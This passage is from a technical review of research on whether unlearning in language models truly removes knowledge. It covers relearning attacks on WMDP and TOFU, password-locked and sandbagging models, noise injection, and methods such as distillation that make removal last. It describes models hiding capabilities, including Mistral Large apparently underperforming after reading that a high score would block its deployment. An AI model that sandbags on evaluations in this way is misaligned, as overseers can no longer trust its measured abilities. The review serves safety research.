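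They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on false facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three of their datasets cover facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Removing overlapping questions from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections left 785 of 3,260. In each dataset, T had 628 facts and V had 157. Unlearning used the facts written as plain sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover only unlearning that lowered accuracy on other tasks by 5% or less.

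Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. The model would then have recovered about 83% of its original accuracy above guessing.

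Stronger unlearning didn't stop the knowledge from returning. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material it was meant to preserve fell to 25%, but retraining still raised accuracy on V to a high level.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model had learned recently. They invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied the same unlearning methods. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference or training on false facts.

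A recovery rate below 35% probably means almost nothing came back. To check independence, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. That figure can exceed 25% partly because it is the best result over several learning rates and stopping points. A model with no knowledge of the birthdays would therefore have a recovery rate of about 32% if the fine-tuned model had known nearly all of them.

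Retraining might have missed birthdays that were still in the weights. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, using other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, even when only some people's birthdays are hidden. This makes real removal the more likely explanation for the low recovery rates, although retraining might still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model.

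Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on its details, since retraining did recover the information with an earlier version that accidentally gave some names two birthdays. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about TOFU, because a model must first learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning. A method that passes a relearning test on TOFU may fail on knowledge from pretraining.

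### Ten examples of ordinary biology

Deeb and Roger used hundreds of facts because they wanted to find any knowledge that remained. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked how little training would be enough to restore it. They measured the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. For comparison, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train one version to refuse such questions. They then fine-tuned each version with LoRA for three passes over a small dataset.

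| Method | Original model | After unlearning or refusal training | After 10 retain examples | After 5 forget examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO (refusal) | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Training on ten retain examples reversed 92% of the drop caused by RMU and 66% of the drop caused by NPO, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Training on a thousand reversed the whole drop for all three methods (RMU, NPO and refusal training). With ten examples, the NPO model recovered less than the model trained to refuse, so NPO gave some extra protection, but RMU gave none.

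The ten examples used by Łucki and colleagues don't contain the answers to the test, but they are about general biology, so describing them as "unrelated" to the hazardous knowledge, as the paper does, is too strong. For NPO and DPO, the examples were also multiple-choice questions with correct answers, the same format as the test. Ten such questions can teach a model to choose an answer instead of refusing, but they can't teach it hundreds of facts about pathogens.

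Two other experiments in the paper rule out reteaching altogether. In the first, the researchers found the direction in which the original and unlearned models' activations differed at each layer, and erased it while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. In the second, they used Wei and colleagues' set-difference method to find weights that mattered for the hazardous questions but not for MMLU. Deleting these weights, 0.9% of the RMU model's total, raised its score from 29.9% to 54.0%. Deleting weights can't add facts about biology, so those weights must have been suppressing knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

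### Jogging a model's memory

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had shown a few months earlier that training a model on loosely related text can bring back knowledge it had unlearned. They chose 15 WMDP questions, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from public articles on the same subjects, and checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. After training on these paragraphs, Zephyr-7B answered 70 questions in its own words, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

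The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with LoRA reduced this to 1.67 for gradient ascent, 1.09 for gradient difference and 1.00 for NPO. Retraining raised the scores to 5.20, 5.20 and 5.08, respectively.

These scores may overstate how much knowledge returned. The judge rated answer quality, and the unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, so some of the gain could come from recovering the ability to write sentences. Łucki and colleagues' accuracy figures are better evidence, because fluent writing doesn't help a model choose the right option.

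Hu and colleagues also explain why retraining on related text might restore unlearned content. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the ones before it, but may leave the associations between tokens in place. The researchers tested this by training Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony", though "Mark" was never a target during retraining.

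The success rate depended on how strong the association had been. After 17 steps of retraining, it was 100% if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, 23% if it had appeared three times, and 0% if it had appeared once. More closely related text also worked better. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time.

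In one experiment, researchers made Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it on text that never mentioned a particular book. After brief unlearning, the retrained model recovered the book's title in more than 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and the success rate fell when retraining continued past about 40 steps.

### Results from 2026

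Newer work broadly confirms that related data can undo unlearning, but disagrees about unrelated data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies methods that, like RMU, disturb a model's internal signals. A small number of forget examples, or examples closely related to them, fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Łucki and colleagues' biology examples may count as related by this standard, in which case the two papers agree.

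*Beyond Forgetting* also reports that training on one of WMDP's subjects, biology or cybersecurity, restores knowledge of the other. Biology papers don't teach cybersecurity, so the model can't have relearned it from them. More likely, unlearning had taught the model one general response to hazardous text, and training on either subject weakened that response.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests its own method, K-FADE, and several older ones by fine-tuning all the weights for 200 steps, with 8 examples per step, on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. None of the methods withstood this retraining. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text best but failed against the biology papers. A developer who controls the model could repair the damage with little compute, because adding the original unlearning change to the retrained weights lowered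 WMDP scores again. This worked even after training on the forget set, but it doesn't help once other people have the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split but replaces ordinary fine-tuning with an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack returned accuracy on V almost to its original level. It recovered several times less accuracy against the paper's own unlearning method than against the next best. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also describes an unlearned model that recovered little beyond the facts an attacker supplied.

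The result can depend on the details of the test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several versions on TOFU and finds that a mixture of forget and retain data is generally more effective than either alone. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the same learning rate recovered nothing from any model, probably because a learning rate suited to Adam is usually far too small for plain gradient descent, so the weights barely moved. Passing such a test doesn't show that a model is robust. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that relearning undid unlearning on TOFU far more than prompt attacks did, so a test that uses only prompts is also too weak.

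### Capabilities hidden on purpose

Researchers have to infer that an unlearned model still has the knowledge. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by deliberately hiding a model's capabilities. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the model's score with the password to measure the hidden ability, then tried to recover that ability without using the password.

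In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate poor answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning for many passes on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, mathematics and other tasks with long answers. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Each answer is one letter, so each example carries less information and is easier to memorize.

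Training a locked model on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored its performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. But training on subjects that had never been locked worked poorly.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on answers from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the locked model still performed worse than it did with the password, however many answers the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations but could check answers automatically, reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

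These locks came from fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained 18-million-parameter models that had a password lock from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One team trained versions of the model to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability in an evaluation, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. One model sandbagged on only one computer-security test, and training on demonstrations from other tasks did not restore its performance on that test.

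On the security test, the password raised that model's score by 13 percentage points, but training on the demonstration raised it by about 35, so training evidently did more than unlock what the model was hiding. Models that weren't hiding anything also sometimes improved by 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, a single example could teach the task outright, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. A large gain after one example therefore doesn't prove that a model had a hidden capability, unless researchers know how much a normal model would gain.

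Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured recovery in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The lock lowered accuracy on school science questions by 77 to 98 points, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of that gap on average. They also recovered 94% to 101% of the gap without training, by setting the activations along one direction in each of a few layers to their values when the password is present. This edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities.

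### Can random noise unlock a model?

Noise contains no information about a task, so if it improves a model's answers, the model must already have the ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of underperforming models. They tried about 100 noise levels with five random patterns and divided the best score by the score without noise.

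With added noise, a password-locked DeepSeek 7B model's best score on GSM8K was 5 times its starting score, and a locked Mistral 7B model's best score on WMDP was 3.12 times its starting score. When the prompt included the password, noise barely changed the best score in either model. Choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky results, but the researchers did the same for the unlocked models, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

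The same effect appeared without a lock. Mistral Large was told to do its best on a mathematics test, but it also read a note warning that a high score would prevent its deployment. It answered 66.6% of the 30 problems correctly. Two noisy versions answered all 30 correctly and didn't mention the note in their reasoning.

Later results are much weaker. Taylor and colleagues found that noise multiplied scores by 1.09 on average when a model was sandbagging and by 1.04 when it wasn't, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. In Le and colleagues' eleven models, noise recovered only 0% to 3% of the gap.

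Part of the disagreement may come from how recovery is measured. If a locked model scores 2% and could score 60%, a fivefold improvement takes it to 10%, which closes only 14% of the gap. The locks also differ, and a random weight change is unlikely to disable one that depends on a few specific directions.

### A hidden capability that stayed hidden

Le and colleagues also strengthened a password-locked model with circuit-breaking, a form of training that diverts the model's internal signals whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap. Yet with the password, the model's accuracy was within 4 points of the original's, and removing the weights that circuit-breaking had added restored the ordinary lock. A relearning test would have suggested that the capability was mostly gone, even though it was intact.

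## Does quick return show that the capability lay along flat directions?

Łucki and colleagues needed only ten biology examples to bring back most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than two points. The small drop in MMLU supports the idea that the knowledge lay along directions in which general loss is flat, as far as a multiple-choice test can. The quick recovery is much weaker evidence, though there is a reasonable argument for taking it seriously.

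### Why unlearning should favour flat directions

A developer who unlearns a forget set wants to raise the loss on it and leave the model's outputs on the retain set as they were. For a small weight change δ, the forget loss rises by about g·δ, where g is its gradient. The outputs on the retain set move away from the original's by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Fisher matrix on the retain set. The change that gives the most forgetting for a given disturbance is therefore proportional to

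(H + μI)⁻¹g

The damping term μI limits how far the weights move. Without it, the formula would give an infinitely long step along any direction where H has no curvature and the forget loss has a slope. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the step length is proportional to the slope of the forget loss divided by h + μ. The weights therefore move furthest along flat directions, as in the similar step that Bach and colleagues used to restore refusal. Where the slopes are equal, those directions also produce most of the forgetting.

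Gradient difference doesn't compute curvature, but its retain term keeps reversing movement along sharp directions, so the weights should also end up moving mostly along flat ones.

This assumes that the forget loss has some slope along the flat directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) describes this condition in terms of coherence, a measure of how much the retain and forget sets interact during training. Forgetting damages performance on the retain set when coherence is high, but when it is low, there are stable directions along which the model can forget without that damage.

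Reversing the unlearning step moves the weights by −δ, back through the same points. In the quadratic approximation, the retain outputs are never further from the original model's on the way back than they were just after unlearning. So if unlearning did little harm to other abilities, reversing it should do little harm too, and nothing on the retain side resists it. But as with harmless fine-tuning, a flat direction only removes resistance, and something else has to move the weights.

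### Gauss-Newton unlearning

K-FADE, the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, calculates this step explicitly. It estimates H with K-FAC or a corrected version, EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's components uvᵀ but makes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one. This corrects K-FAC's error of counting a behaviour's rarity twice, instead of once, in its estimated curvature.

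They estimate H from retain data alone, because adding forget data generally made the edits less specific. That makes sense, since forget data would make directions that matter only for the forget set look sharp, and the step would avoid them. They also scale each step to change the retain outputs by roughly the same amount.

They took four steps to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and four more for cybersecurity. Each biology step used 2,500 forget-set sequences, with 4,000 Wikipedia sequences as the retain data. They changed only MLP weights in layers 3 to 6. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. On 30,000 general instructions, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM, another unlearning method.

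The researchers also tried an estimate that needs less computation because it gives each weight its own curvature and ignores interactions between weights. In a small model trained on TOFU's fictional authors, this estimate changed the outputs on the retain data much more for the same amount of forgetting, so the useful flat directions evidently combine many weights.

If flatness made knowledge return quickly, K-FADE's edit should have been easier to reverse than RMU's or ELM's. All three failed when the models were trained on biology papers or forget-set text. Training on Wikipedia text returned the RMU and ELM models to the original biology score, but K-FADE held up better.

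The curvature of the retain loss may explain this. If unlearning has moved the weights some distance along an eigenvector of H, each step of gradient descent on the retain loss multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature along the eigenvector. With η = 0.02, 200 steps undo 98% of the change along an eigenvector with a curvature of 1, but only 0.04% of the change along one with a curvature of 0.0001. The real contrast is probably smaller, because the researchers' attack used a version of Adam, which takes larger steps along flat directions than plain gradient descent does. K-FADE had used Wikipedia text to choose directions along which the loss on that text was flat, so training on more of it had little effect along them. The loss on biology papers presumably did slope along those directions.

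Flatness on the retain loss can therefore make unlearning last longer when the retraining data resembles the retain set.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows what the speed of return measures. Its output on forget-set inputs is the product of two weights, a and g, and the correct output is 5. Other weights determine its output on all other inputs, so general loss does not depend on a or g. Training has set a = 5 and g = 1.

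Unlearning sets g to 0 and leaves a at 5, so the output ag falls to 0. Someone then retrains the model on the forget loss ½(ag − 5)² with a learning rate of 0.02. Each step raises g by 0.02 × (5 − ag) × a and a by 0.02 × (5 − ag) × g. The first step raises g to 0.5 and the output to 2.5. After three steps, the output is about 4.41, or 88% of the target.

A model that never learned the task might start with a = g = 0.1. After three steps its output is still below 0.02, and it takes 42 steps to pass 88%. General loss is completely flat along both weights in both models, but the unlearned model recovers faster because it still has a = 5, which makes the forget loss about 50 times steeper along g than in the new model.

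The surviving weight could even lie along a sharp direction. Suppose predicting ordinary text also requires a to be 5, so general loss rises steeply when a changes. Unlearning that protects the retain set would leave a alone and change g, as before, and the output would return at the same speed. Knowledge of a dangerous pathogen could work like this if it relies on general biology that the retain set protects. The update (H + μI)⁻¹g barely changes the weights along sharp directions, so any part of the capability stored there remains.

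A sharp general loss along g wouldn't slow the return either, because the retraining uses only the forget loss. But general ability would then fall during unlearning and recover during retraining. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of retraining steps whether a direction is flat on general loss. They have to measure general loss as the weights move along that direction.

In one sense, a does lie along a flat direction after unlearning. When g is 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of a, so a is a free parameter under the behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed. A description of only the unlearned model's behaviour would leave out a, the weight responsible for the fast recovery.

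### Models that never learned the material

Relearning tests need a control like the new model in this example. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built one for real language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs approached zero.

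The two models now behaved almost identically on these texts. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and also learned to copy the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. Another experiment, in which the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division, showed the same pattern.

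This is strong evidence that a model can keep a capability in its weights after its outputs no longer show any trace of it. It's also a counterexample to the inference that a capability that returns quickly must have lain along flat directions. The bilingual model's Korean came back quickly, even though half of its training text was Korean, so a direction that was sharp on Korean would also have been sharp on average over all the training text.

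Other comparisons use TOFU, where researchers can fine-tune a control model on the retained authors only. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports extraction strength for Llama-3.2-1B. This score is high when the model needs only the start of an answer to produce the rest. The table shows some of the paper's results, averaged over forget sets of three sizes. The last column gives the distance between the original and unlearned weights.

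| Model | Before retraining | After retain data only | After forget and retain data | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.77 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 120.6 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 81.4 |

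The control's score hardly changed even when the retraining data included forget-set examples, so the attack was too short to teach the material from scratch. The RMU model's score almost quadrupled after retraining on authors it was meant to retain, and that data could not have taught it about the authors it was meant to forget.

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a control. They unlearned 10% of the TOFU data (the forget set) and then retrained the model on a random tenth of that set. Extraction strength stayed low throughout in the control, a model that had never seen the forget set. It rebounded in models unlearned with RMU and rose least after NPO.

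Choi and colleagues also replaced Adam with a spectral update, which rescales the singular components of each weight matrix's gradient to the same size so that the weak components change as much as the strong ones. For all three unlearning losses they tested, this left less extractable knowledge after retraining than Adam did. With NPO, the model stayed close to the control throughout. However, TOFU knowledge comes from fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to facts from pretraining.

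A control can also show whether unlearning reaches the same kind of solution as never learning. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) used a retrained model as the control, drew a straight line in weight space from it to an unlearned model, and tested models along the line. Two models are linearly connected if performance changes smoothly along the line between them, without a sudden barrier. Earlier research found that linearly connected models tend to rely on similar internal mechanisms.

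Of the unlearning methods tested, only NPO passed this test on measures of forgetting. Performance on what the models should retain was fairly stable along the line for every method except gradient ascent. These results are more direct evidence about flatness than the speed of return, because they come from measurements along a particular weight direction. For most of the unlearned models, retained ability is nearly flat along the direction to the retrained model, but forgetting is not. However, the evidence comes from benchmark scores, which may not reflect small changes in loss.

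Cheng and Amiri also tested models at points on the line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. The models behaved like the original for much of the way, then changed rapidly. Word-for-word recitation usually weakened before the underlying knowledge did. Because forgetting was uneven along the line, the curvature at the original weights may be a poor guide to the effects of an unlearning change of realistic size.

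Some unlearned models regain the material more slowly than a control. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned one class of picture with generators retrained without it. After the same attack, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. The two-weight model allows for both outcomes. If unlearning set both a and g to exactly 0, the two slopes would be zero and gradient descent would never restore the output, even though general loss would be as flat as before.

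### Shared representations

The training data in these tests often has little to do with the knowledge that returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes this to internal signals that many texts share. The researchers computed the principal components of the signals in Llama-3.1-8B's MLP layers on forget-set text, which are directions ordered by how much the signals vary along them. Gradient ascent mainly changed the signals along the top few components. Retraining often reversed over 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components.

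They also derive this pattern from a simplified model of training. After T retraining steps, the share of the change that training has reversed along component k is about

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the signals along that component and c is a constant. With cT = 0.03, retraining reverses 95% of the change along a component with variance 100, and 3% of the change along one with variance 1.

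This is almost the opposite of what the flatness argument predicts. Signal variance is one of the two factors in K-FAC's curvature estimate, so weights with a high-variance input tend to be sharp unless the loss is insensitive to their output. The variance here comes from forget-set text, but the researchers argue that the top components are widely shared across samples.

They tested the idea with two techniques that keep unlearning away from the top components. CIR removes these components from the gradient before each update, and MCU leaves them out of the unlearning loss. They combined these techniques with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of MLP layers on forget-set text to be at right angles to the original outputs. They then retrained each model on 80% of a set of cybersecurity questions and tested it on the rest. The original model's accuracy was 57.6%.

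| Unlearning method | Loss on Wikipedia text (original = 1.000) | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.207 | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + CIR | 1.006 | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 1.006 | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The two methods that raised the loss on Wikipedia text most were also the easiest to reverse, and the most durable method barely raised it. So in this experiment, the changes that were reversed fastest were the ones furthest from flat. As a further check on the last method, the researchers excluded the same number of middle or random components instead of the top ones. Accuracy after retraining was about 37%, compared with 31.6% when they excluded the top ones, so it matters which components unlearning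 avoids.

### Distance and steepness

Unlearning may also be easy to reverse because it moves the weights only a short distance. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples rose from around 50% after unlearning to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. They could predict how well a model resisted this recovery from the distance between its weights and the original model's, and from whether the two models were linearly connected.

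In language models, the distance that unlearning moves the weights is by itself a poor predictor of how much knowledge retraining restores. In the TOFU table, RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, but when the retraining data included both sets, extraction strength rose by 0.64 after RMU and 0.21 after NPO. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, selective pruning moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did, yet retraining restored more of the knowledge after pruning. Some of that distance may have no effect on recovery. In the toy model, adding 100 to an unused third weight would move the model much further from the original without delaying its recovery.

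*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes a score that accounts for which weights changed. A weight counts as important for forgetting if it is large and its input signal is stronger on the forget set than on the retain set. The score is the cosine similarity between these importances and the squared weight changes, minus the same similarity for weights important for retaining. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the paper's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Much of this advantage probably comes from distinguishing pruning from ordinary training, since the researchers say that the score separates the training methods only coarsely.

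Their own method, forget-retain pruning, deletes weights that score high for forgetting, with a penalty on those that matter for retaining. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so training on retain data barely changes a weight whose input is close to zero on that data, and the deletion survives. K-FAC would also rank such a weight as flat on the retain loss, so here too flatness protects the unlearning from retraining on retain data. The protection weakens when the attacker has forget data, which activates those inputs again.

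The low probability of the correct answers after unlearning can explain only a little of the forget loss's steepness. As with refusals, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score (logit) has size 1 − q, where q is the token's probability. This is 0.75 for a model guessing among four answers and can never exceed 1, so pushing q to zero makes the slope at most a third steeper. A large difference in speed has to come from how strongly the weights affect the score, as *a* does in the two-weight model. That kind of steepness results from the stored structure, so it isn't a competing explanation.

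### Can flattening the forget loss make removal last?

Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025 to combine NPO with sharpness-aware training, which Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) later tested in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. If L is the unlearning objective and ρ is how far the training shifts the weights before each step, the method minimises, to first order,

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖

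Like ASAM, this favours flat regions, but the flatness is in the forget objective around the unlearned model, which is different from flatness in general loss.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. As unlearning continued, the model's knowledge of the retain set dropped to near zero. They also retrained a less damaged version on text from the forget set:

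| Method and measure | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO: forgotten knowledge | 0.3 | 16.5 | 34.1 |
| NPO: word-for-word recitation | 3.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| NPO: retained knowledge | 32.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO: forgotten knowledge | 0.0 | 13.3 | 35.4 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO: word-for-word recitation | 3.5 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO: retained knowledge | 8.7 | 29.0 | 60.7 |

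By 100 steps, sharpness-aware training offered no protection for knowledge and only a little against recitation. Yan and colleagues compared it with their own method, PRISM, which also smooths the model's internal signals and removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient. PRISM kept recitation to 6.8, but its score for forgotten knowledge was 33.0, hardly better than the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also finds that sharpness-aware training helps inconsistently and often somewhat reduces general ability.

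One possible reason is that NPO's gradient fades as forgetting succeeds. The NPO objective is then flat whether or not the weights still hold the answer. Retraining uses the ordinary loss, which can still be steep at the same weights.

Cheng and Amiri looked for smoother regions of the loss by averaging model weights. They found a curved path between two unlearned models along which forgetting and retained performance stayed steady, then averaged the weights of five models on it, including the two ends. The averaged model withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than an ordinary NPO model. They attribute this to the smoother loss, but the K-FADE results suggest that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is a fairly weak attack.

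### When resistance is only damage

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has destroyed its other abilities too. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 2.1 for forgotten knowledge after 100 retraining steps, far below the score for every other method, but it also scored only 2.6 for the knowledge it was meant to retain.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds the same problem among 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version, which had been changed selectively, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions. Versions with large changes to their general behaviour regained little because they had already collapsed. Even methods that avoid collapse can reduce general performance. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest form of forget-retain pruning withstood retraining on retain data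 but lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Distillation, noise and data filtering

Lee and colleagues' experiment with the oracle suggests that discarding the old weights is a more reliable approach. They unlearned a capability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible. They then distilled the unlearned model by training a new model, starting from random weights, to copy its outputs. The new models relearned the capability much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

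The result depended on how well the first stage worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The uncertainty-based method preserved more of the addition and subtraction ability (80%) and removed more of the multiplication and division ability (1.3%). Models distilled after this method also resisted relearning better than those distilled after RMU.

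Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise and α and β control how much of the old model survives. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the damage. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly combines weight decay with noise, repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones to slow relearning.

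The two-weight model shows why this can work. With α = 0.6 and no noise, UNDO shrinks a from 5 to 2, so the first retraining step restores 8% of the output instead of 50%. Distillation doesn't raise a again, because it copies an output of 0, which every value of a gives when g is 0. It therefore repairs damage that changes the outputs but not damage along directions where the distillation loss is flat.

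UNDO's strongest setting made models as resistant to relearning as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a developer to find every relevant document. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. But the comparison with perfect filtering used small models, and the unwanted capability was a whole language or half of the arithmetic operations.

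## How can an interpretability method find structure that the average loss hides?

The simplest way to find a behaviour that few inputs call on is to average over those inputs alone. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, do this with the learning coefficient, the exponent behind the effective parameter count. Let V_q(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss on a dataset q stays within ε of its starting value. The data-refined learning coefficient is

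λ(q) = −log₂[V_q(ε/2) / V_q(ε)], as ε shrinks to zero

If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε divides it by 2^λ, and the formula gives λ. The researchers can also measure the volume over the weights of a single attention head, with all other weights fixed. In practice, they sample nearby weights with a noisy form of gradient descent and estimate λ from how much the average loss at those samples exceeds the loss at the original weights.

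Wang and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Two of its heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. These heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but on code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Deleting that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the measurement. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values, because nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer.

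For refusal, measuring curvature on harmful requests alone could help a lot. When one request in ten million was harmful, a direction with curvature 10 on harmful requests counted as about 0.01 of a parameter. With the same settings, it counts as 0.99999 of a parameter on harmful requests alone. Many directions that the model needs for grammar also count as nearly a full parameter on these requests, so researchers would have to compare the result with ordinary text to find the directions specific to refusal.

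The bigger weakness is that someone has to choose the subset of inputs. For example, a researcher who doesn't know the password to one of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models can't collect inputs that contain it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method that needs no such choice. In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue along a single weight direction. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but deleting the direction should make no difference on all other inputs.

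APD looks for such directions by writing the network's weights θ* as a sum of components P_c. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

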